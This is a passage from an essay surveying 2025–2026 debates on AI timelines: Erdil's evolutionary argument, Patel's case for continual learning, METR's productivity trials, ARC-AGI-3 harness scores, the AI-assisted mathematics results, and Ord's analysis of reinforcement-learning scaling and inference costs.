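AI's history fits the theory only partly. Sight evolved long ago, yet recognising objects in photographs was one of the first great successes of modern neural networks, in 2012, a decade before fluent chatbots. Researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train the networks on. No similar collection exists for robot movements or office workers' decisions, so a shortage of data could explain the lag in those areas just as well as evolution does. Erdil partly agreed, since he expected AI to do best where it has plenty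 of data and people have no especially efficient method. But companies can collect more data, and this might take years rather than decades.

It is also hard to say how old agency is. Patel objected that long-term planning separates people from other animals, which would make it a recent skill that AI should master soon. Erdil replied that animals can pursue long-term goals too, and that language and culture mainly gave people better training data. Both views are reasonable, so the theory can predict either early or late success. Erdil's own test seems to support Patel's view, because people differ enormously in how well they manage a long project.

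Asked what would change his mind, Erdil said that rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency would matter even more to him than revenue. METR's time horizons for software tasks have grown quickly since then, but Erdil had criticised the tasks as too compact and too clearly scored, so he could still say this isn't the evidence he asked for. METR's rougher data from other fields show similar growth from much lower levels. If a field's time horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but doubles every seven months, it will reach software's current level in about four years. On that evidence, the paradox is a better guide to the order in which AI gains abilities than to how long the last of them will take.

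### Erdil's warning against extrapolation

In an earlier essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) had himself warned against judging future AI by its present weaknesses. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It did not mention answering questions, writing programs or solving mathematics problems, all of which were central to AI by 2025. Erdil criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu for a similar mistake in estimating that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. Erdil thought this figure was reasonable only if future AI did the same tasks as current models, but better.

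For abilities that AI does not have at all, Erdil recommended starting from the brain. AI companies can already match the computation that it uses in a lifetime, so what they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP of useful computation, a limit that comes from thermodynamics. AI developers had spent perhaps 10^30 FLOP in total, at the top of his range. Erdil assumed that the amount needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to lie anywhere between those exponents, and that total spending would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030:

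Chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = (33 − 30) ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

He halved this to allow for errors in the model, but added that the true chance of human-level AI should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. In the debate with Barnett, he put the chance of matching the brain by the end of the decade at about 15%.

The same assumption produces a long median. A 50% chance requires 7.5 more orders of magnitude, or about 30 million times as much computation, and spending cannot keep growing fast enough to reach that soon. But 10^45 is the most that evolution could have used, and it may have used far less. If the upper limit were 10^38, the chance by 2030 would be 38%, and four more orders of magnitude would be enough for 50%. The calculation is a good argument against ruling out either early or late dates, but it gives little support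 to any particular median.

The warning also weakens part of Erdil's case for long timelines. He was pessimistic about agency partly because the models of early 2025 were bad at it, but models had been just as bad at mathematics a few years earlier.

### Is a new kind of system needed?

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that learns as the brain does, argued in two essays in June 2025 that if AI lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, improving language models may not be the way to find one. People invented language, farming and science without examples to copy. Byrnes thinks they could do this because the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have not yet discovered. He thinks language models cannot make such inventions without examples.

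This view doesn't imply a late date. Byrnes thinks that once someone finds the algorithm, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research. A forecaster who agrees with him should put less weight on trends in language models and allow for a sudden breakthrough, which could come early or late. The clearest evidence against his view would be a language model that, without human direction, developed a new field over a long period by building on its own discoveries.

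Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the missing ability was an understanding of the physical world. He argues that predicting words cannot teach a system enough about how objects behave, and that it needs to learn an internal model of the world from video and other sensory data, then use that model to plan.

LeCun used to illustrate this with simple questions about what happens to one object when someone moves another. Erdil noted in his debate with Barnett that models have become increasingly good at answering them. That counts against LeCun's claim about what models can learn from text, although describing how a cup will fall is much easier than catching it. Erdil instead concluded that this could not have been the decisive gap, because models had learned to answer the questions and the economy had not been transformed.

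In September 2026, LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. His claim is getting harder to test because developers keep changing what they build. Current models learn from images and reinforcement learning as well as text, and if a later version learned from video and controlled a robot, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still a language model. LeCun could be right that text alone is not enough, and a descendant of today's models could still reach human level.

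### Whether language models can have original ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense*, a July 2025 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said that originality was the ability AI still lacked. He calls an idea "originary" if someone arrives at it independently, even if other people had it first. He argued that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, and that language models do not learn this way.

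As signs of the difference, he said that models did badly on novel tasks, needed far more data than people do, and did far less with their knowledge than a person who knew as much would. Like Erdil, he appealed to evolution, but he drew a stronger conclusion. He thought that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an extremely rich search, and that researchers had only a few of them. He wanted forecasters to explain why success at a growing list of familiar tasks should soon lead to success at original ones.

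Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. He first argued that models had risen from primary-school to graduate level in six years, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that models learn from what people write, so they might well stop there. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated.

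His better argument was that developers had already changed their methods twice, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason. A model that learns from its own successful attempts is no longer limited to imitating people. In principle, it could keep combining known facts until it reached every conclusion that follows from them, which Demski called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. Models could also sometimes infer a rule nobody had stated. Some could write the code for an unknown function after training only on its inputs and outputs.

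He also doubted that models would always need so much data. In a competition called BabyLM, teams trained models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of the models matched GPT-2 after the teams changed the network and trained on the same data repeatedly. This is encouraging, but GPT-2 is far less capable than an adult.

A listener named Mateusz compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, in which fixing one weakness only reveals the next. Demski replied that AI developers can fail and try again as many times as they like, and that they only need to fix the weaknesses that stop AI from taking over the research. That is a good reason to expect progress to continue, but we can't tell from it how many attempts developers will need.

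Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that the models of the time were poor at original work. When Demski asked one to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible but circular argument, and with newer models the error was only harder to find. Erdil had similarly told Patel in April that although reasoning models had more knowledge than any person, he had never seen one produce a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician, or make an interesting connection between two fields. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only about six months.

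### The mathematics results of 2026

A possible connection of that kind appeared in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem on its own, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. Peer review was still pending.

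OpenAI made a much larger claim in September 2026, when it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system found that it can, through a vortex whose speed grows without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens.

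OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but on 20 November mathematicians still considered it apparently correct but not fully vetted, according to an AFP report in Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that results without them could contain errors.

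The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of originality than of ability. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had resolved a related problem. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said that OpenAI's system took the same route as he and Alpöge, who had been using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some people accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company strongly denies this. Until someone settles that dispute, it is hard to say where the main idea came from.

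On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Several independent programs had checked it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he also verified it on his own computer.

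The proof's correctness is therefore much better established than that of most new mathematics. Recognition will take longer. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize, and its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

The proof also bears more directly on originality. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the step most likely to astonish mathematicians. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026), a classic argument works in a simpler setting but relies on an ingredient that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude replaced that ingredient with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. In August, Anthropic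 had said it did not expect Claude's methods at the time to lead to a proof.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't show who thought of it. The main account of Claude's contribution comes from an Anthropic employee, who published it the day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, so it is too early to judge how new its ideas are.

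Even with these doubts, Erdil's remark that models made no interesting connections is out of date, and Benson-Tilsen's claim that they do badly on truly novel tasks has become very hard to defend in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen's broader claim could still be right, because people chose these famous problems, a program could check every step, and a search through 130 billion tokens is nothing like a child working out what a chair is. It would be better evidence against him if an AI posed a new question or introduced a concept that mathematicians went on to use. METR's test-design exercise produced no useful designs, which suggests that AIs are still weak at choosing good questions.

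Erdil's forecast is less affected, because he never treated progress in mathematics as decisive. He admitted to Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about that progress, but said it hardly mattered to his timeline, because the economy employs few mathematicians and science depends on many other things that AI would also have to provide. He had also predicted in March 2025 that AI would master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution had done so little to improve people's reasoning about science. The Riemann proof is the kind of result his theory predicts, so it isn't evidence for or against his view of agency, which has to be tested in ordinary jobs.

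## Second half of 2025: learning on the job and performance in real work

In ordinary jobs, the models of 2025 were less useful than their test scores suggested. METR's time horizons kept growing throughout the year, yet several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their forecasts for human-level AI later. Most of them did not dispute the scores but had come to doubt that a model that did well on short, self-contained tasks could do a whole job.

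### Patel's case for continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel came to this view by trying to use models in his work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent over 100 hours building small AI tools for his podcast, and that the experience had lengthened his timelines. He asked models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, even though the tasks are short and consist entirely of language, which is where models should be at their best.

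Patel was more bothered that the models stayed at five. His human editors became extremely good because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and improved their own ways of working. A model starts each session with the same parameters it had in the last one. It lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting skills from experience after training has ended.

Patel thinks users can teach a model only by rewriting its instructions, which he compares to teaching children the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the saxophone, hears the result and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never held a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play Charlie Parker from the notes, however good they become.

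The comparison is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is very different from written work, and a model can follow 50 pages of instructions better than a child can. But an editor's sense of what makes a good clip is also hard to write down.

### Why notes and long contexts are only a partial substitute

Models do learn within a session. Patel found that a model wrote the first few paragraphs of an essay badly, but after he rewrote them, it made good suggestions for the next one. It could do this because his versions were in its context window, the text a model can take into account while it works. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

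Patel later gave figures that help explain the difference. The parameters of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had room for only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token in its context window, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. That is why a model answers questions about a book much better with the chapter in front of it than from memory. The size of this working data is also why a model can't keep everything it has ever seen in its context window. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself.

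Developers therefore compress long sessions. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, replaces the earlier part of a long session with a written summary, a process called compaction. Patel complained that the model would then undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the improvement. Anyone writing such a summary has to guess which details will matter later. Notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for anything the note-taker has not consciously noticed.

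A developer could instead change the model's parameters, either by training it further on Patel's own edits or by using reinforcement learning. Patel objected that reinforcement learning would require somebody to build a practice environment for each part of the job, whereas a human editor can learn from a remark alone.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a simple round of further training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that no company had yet turned this into an easy product. He also thought that people learn on the job much as reinforcement learning works, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree and both are shrinking. That seems right in principle, though a difference of degree can be very large. DeepSeek's method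 needed 16 scored attempts at every problem, which is far more feedback than an employer would give on each podcast clip.

### Patel's dates

Patel's forecasts were less sceptical than his argument might suggest. He gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices, and a 50% chance that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Two researchers at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect the tax agent by the end of 2026. He thought this was too early because an attempt might take two hours before anyone could score it, and because there is no huge collection of recorded computer use to train on, as there is for text.

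Patel also disagreed with Bricken, who thought that even if research stopped altogether, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear in that case. But he expected enormous effects once continual learning arrived, because copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned.

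In December he added a dilemma, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that trained models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is "not imminent" if they won't. But the spending can make sense even if models will soon learn on the job. A company can sell a model with Excel skills today while it works on continual learning, and a model that can already use Excel will have less to learn in an accountant's office.

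In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. That would put it between late 2030 and 2035, so his forecast had hardly changed.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a somewhat longer forecast in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He expected it to take a decade to build agents that a company would employ like a member of staff. He said that current agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well and did not remember what people told them. He admitted that his estimate came from intuition, after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed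 and fail.

Karpathy compared continual learning to sleep. During the day a person builds up something like a context window, and at night the brain seems to distil part of it into lasting changes. Language models have no such stage. He imagined one in which a model would review what had happened, create practice material from it, and use that material to train a small set of parameters specific to one person.

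Karpathy had also just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot, and found AI agents of little help. He had written his own code to coordinate eight chips, replacing a standard component, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. He concluded that they were "not very good at code that has never been written before". He gave this as a reason for expecting automated AI research later than *AI 2027* did, since new methods require that kind of code. This is one programmer's experience with the models available in one month, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to argue that models cannot go beyond familiar patterns. But a model that can find a new proof could still be bad at working within someone else's unusual program.

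A month later Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made a more general version of the complaint to Patel, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Karpathy's other argument came from self-driving cars. He had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, yet more than ten years later he did not consider the problem solved. He attributes this to a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. During his five years at Tesla, the team added two or three nines. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

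Patel objected that self-driving was delayed largely by the need to solve basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some extent, and that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy agreed about copying but doubted that models already have as much of these abilities as Patel supposed. The number of nines of reliability needed also varies between jobs. An agent that handles medical records may need five nines, but an AI researcher whose experiments usually fail can still be very productive. The argument is therefore stronger for unsupervised work where mistakes are serious than for the research loop that short forecasts depend on.

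### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Patel and Karpathy were describing their own impressions, and METR had already found that such impressions can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reported a randomised trial with 16 programmers. On average, each had worked on their open-source project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

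The programmers listed 246 real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The jobs took two hours on average. The programmers predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and most recorded their screens.

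| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers afterwards believed it had taken about 80 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%.

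The recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down. The last explanation is very close to Patel's complaint. METR's time-horizon tasks require little such knowledge because they are self-contained. In a preliminary test on some of the real projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function of the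 code right but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

The slowdown applies to a small and unusual group, and METR warned that AI might considerably speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The more lasting result is that skilled programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, even after weeks of using it. Forecasts that rely on programmers' reports of their own productivity have to allow for errors of that size.

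### What the follow-up could not establish

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished jobs in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

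The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 8.5, a saving of 15%. But if the programmer holds those three jobs back from the trial, the trial measures no saving.

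METR concluded that AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, a method with different weaknesses. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. Some of the extra speed goes into work that was not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard nobody needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

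METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot published on 30 November, avoids the problem of held-back jobs by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain from having AI at all, and it used a task where success can be measured by timing the program. Still, the result makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

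### ARC-AGI-3 and learning an unfamiliar world

In March 2026 ARC Prize published a benchmark that comes closer to Patel's concern, because the model must learn as it goes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the player has to discover what each action does, which object it controls and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score counts every action from the first attempt onwards, including those spent exploring, and compares the total with that of people who were also new to the game:

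Score for a completed level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 100 actions to complete a level, an AI that needs 200 scores 25%, and one that needs 1,000 scores 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than people can score up to 115% on that level.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra. Each score came from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's actions.

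| Model | Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | notes it chooses to write | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, but this combines the effects of a better model and better memory. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

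Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than with notes and maximum reasoning. That setting left little reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

These results support Patel's view of notes, since Astra lost more than a third of the available score when it relied on them. They fit less well with his expectation that compaction would work badly outside programming. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Developers can practise on the benchmark's public games, so the format may not have been entirely new to Astra. Even so, it is now hard to argue that models learn unfamiliar things much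 more slowly than people within a single session.

Patel had always granted that models learn during a session. His claim was about what remains afterwards, and playing a game doesn't change Astra's parameters. A game's definite rules also fit into a short description, while an employer's preferences may not. A direct test would be to keep a model in one job for six months and check whether its work kept improving as a new employee's does.

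### Automating research without learning as people do

The most important reply to Patel is that AI research does not have to wait for continual learning, even if much of what he says about jobs is right. An *AI 2027* co-author who commented on his June essay agreed with him about nearly everything else. By then, the co-author's median forecast for a superhuman coder was early 2028, close to Patel's date for the tax agent. The co-author's median for AI that learns on the job was the end of 2028, four years before Patel's, because automated coders would speed up the search for better learning methods. In *AI 2027*, companies start with a crude solution, training the model on new data from real jobs every week and later every day, until AI researchers find a more elegant one.

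Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people. He thought that when models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, it was usually because they got confused or planned poorly, which better training could fix, and seldom because they couldn't learn on the job. To show how demanding human-level learning would be, he compared the computation in a human lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with the 10^27 FLOP that training runs would soon reach. A system that learned as much as a person does from each unit of computation and experience could get the equivalent of over 3,000 lifetimes from one run. It would be vastly superhuman almost at once, whereas automating AI research may require much less.

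AI companies can also make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, 1,000 copies doing that job can collect the practice in the time one person would take, and a single round of training can pass the result on to all of them. This works for skills that many customers need, including most programming, but not for learning one podcaster's taste, because only one job provides that practice.

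In AI research, running experiments and writing code are similar enough across projects for a company to train models on them in bulk. But a research project also depends on remembering why last month's idea failed, and a model that has forgotten may well try it again. Evidence from 2026 supports the view that bulk training can work for experiments and coding. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. However, these tasks fit within a single session, so the results are weak evidence about projects that last for months.

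Patel has since moved closer to this view of research. His more recent comparison of AI research with mathematics is consistent with AI automating AI research while it still edits podcasts poorly.

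## Late 2025 to 2026: what reasoning costs and how long spending can grow

Running 1,000 copies of a model to make up for slow learning is practical only if the copies are cheap to run. Reasoning models made that less certain, because they may write thousands or millions of tokens before they finish a task. A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it pays again every time someone uses the model.

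This affects timelines in two ways. First, the price of a task determines how many AI workers anyone can afford once AI can do a job. Second, the source of recent gains affects how long they can continue. Developers who find a better way to train a model can look for others. But if a gain came only from spending 30 times as much on each answer, the next gain of that kind would multiply the bill by 30 again, and hiring a person would soon be cheaper.

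### How many AI workers a budget buys

Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimated what agents cost per hour of human work, using a METR chart that plots spending on each model against the length of task it can complete. Human engineers cost at least $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which were near the limit of its ability.

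A price per task gives a number of workers as follows:

AI workers = yearly budget ÷ (price per attempt ÷ success rate × tasks a person does in a year)

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can do 1,000 two-hour tasks. At $120 an hour, GPT-5 costs $240 per attempt. It fails about half the time, so each success costs $480 and a year's work costs $480,000. The table shows what $1 billion a year would buy. The 70% success rate comes from METR's curve for GPT-5, and the last row uses a later estimate of what AI costs relative to people.

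| Worker | Cost of a year's work | Workers for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer at $120 an hour | $240,000 | 4,200 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, 50% success | $480,000 | 2,100 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks, 70% success | $37,000 | 27,000 |
| AI at 3% of the human cost | $7,200 | 139,000 |

The same model can save or waste money, depending on how close the task is to the limit of what the model can do. The calculation also assumes that noticing a failed attempt costs nothing, which is roughly true for code with good tests but false for most office work. Ord suspected that METR's chart overstated OpenAI's prices, perhaps several times over, so comparing the two GPT-5 rows with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the engineer.

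Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a similar estimate for a whole company and put the number at about seven million. That is about 0.2% of the world's workforce, too few for explosive economic growth even if each could fully replace a person. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity companies were building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If that is right, a shortage of chips would not delay the effects of AGI for long, though it might still delay AGI itself.

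### How little a long attempt can teach

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains like those of 2024 and 2025. One of his reasons is that a model learns very little from each long attempt, as he argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measures how much it learns in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

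In pretraining, the model learns from every token, because the text contains the correct answer to each prediction. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But the model can usually narrow the choice a great deal from the words before it, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 trained on about 10^13 tokens and that its parameters could store about 3 × 10^13 bits, which is also about 3 bits per token.

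In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets one result at the end, however long the attempt. If *p* is its chance of success, the result carries this much information:

Bits per attempt = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and less when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, because the result is then easy to predict. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so Ord takes 10,000 as typical of early reasoning models. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens.

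| Training | Most that a model can learn from a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,000,000 bits |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens, 50% success | 100 bits |
| Attempts of a million tokens, 50% success | 1 bit |
| Attempts of a million tokens, 99% success | 0.08 bits |

By this measure, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as the shorter attempts and three million times as much as the longer ones. The gap will widen as developers train agents on projects lasting weeks. The last row also helps explain why making a model reliable takes so much training. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time learns almost nothing from another success, and it fails only about once in 100 attempts.

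Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. A scorer that gives marks for partial success provides more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. A few bits can make a large difference if the model already has the right ideas, because choosing one strategy out of 1,000 takes only ten bits. If reinforcement learning mainly selects among solutions that the base model can already find, as Yue and colleagues claimed, it may need little information.

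Reinforcement learning has worked, but Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what it teaches. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses, whereas pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects without anyone choosing them individually. He therefore expects newer models to improve greatly at the tasks developers train them on and to show fewer surprising abilities elsewhere, so a higher benchmark score would mean less than it used to. This hypothesis is sensible and fits the disappointment in 2025 over how narrow the gains were. But Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, that people outside the companies still have very little idea how much training on checkable tasks improves other work.

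### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

Ord also tried to measure how quickly the returns diminish. In OpenAI's graphs of o1's results on AIME problems, using 100 times as much computation on each answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* concluded from these slopes that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. OpenAI's training curve for o3 was consistent with this.

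Even with such poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first, because it began as a tiny part of total training computation. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of computation and reinforcement learning uses 1% as much. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or by 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 2 units, and the one after that to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

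Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the strongest reply to Ord, whose argument depends on reinforcement learning having half the slope of inference. That slope is hard to estimate because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, which show only a few points each. It also depends on the training method. In one set of experiments, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as the group-comparison method DeepSeek had used. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they don't refute Ord's figure, but doubling the slope for reinforcement learning would close the gap.

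Ord was right that the cheap phase would end soon, since reinforcement learning made up most of training computation by October 2026. His expectation that little else could replace it looks weaker. He had written that pretraining had stalled, but Wiblin relays a rumour that Claude Mythos Preview has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models before it. When Mythos appeared, Anthropic's own capability index rose about as much in three months as it normally would in six. A larger pretraining run would explain the jump, and companies can do another whenever they have enough new chips.

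### How much of the progress came from longer answers

If developers can't improve models cheaply through training, they can still have them reason for longer. Ord argued that most of the early gains had come from this longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its base. For each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate the model's score with answers as short as the base model's. He credited any improvement over the base model at that length to training, and the rest to longer reasoning.

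| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
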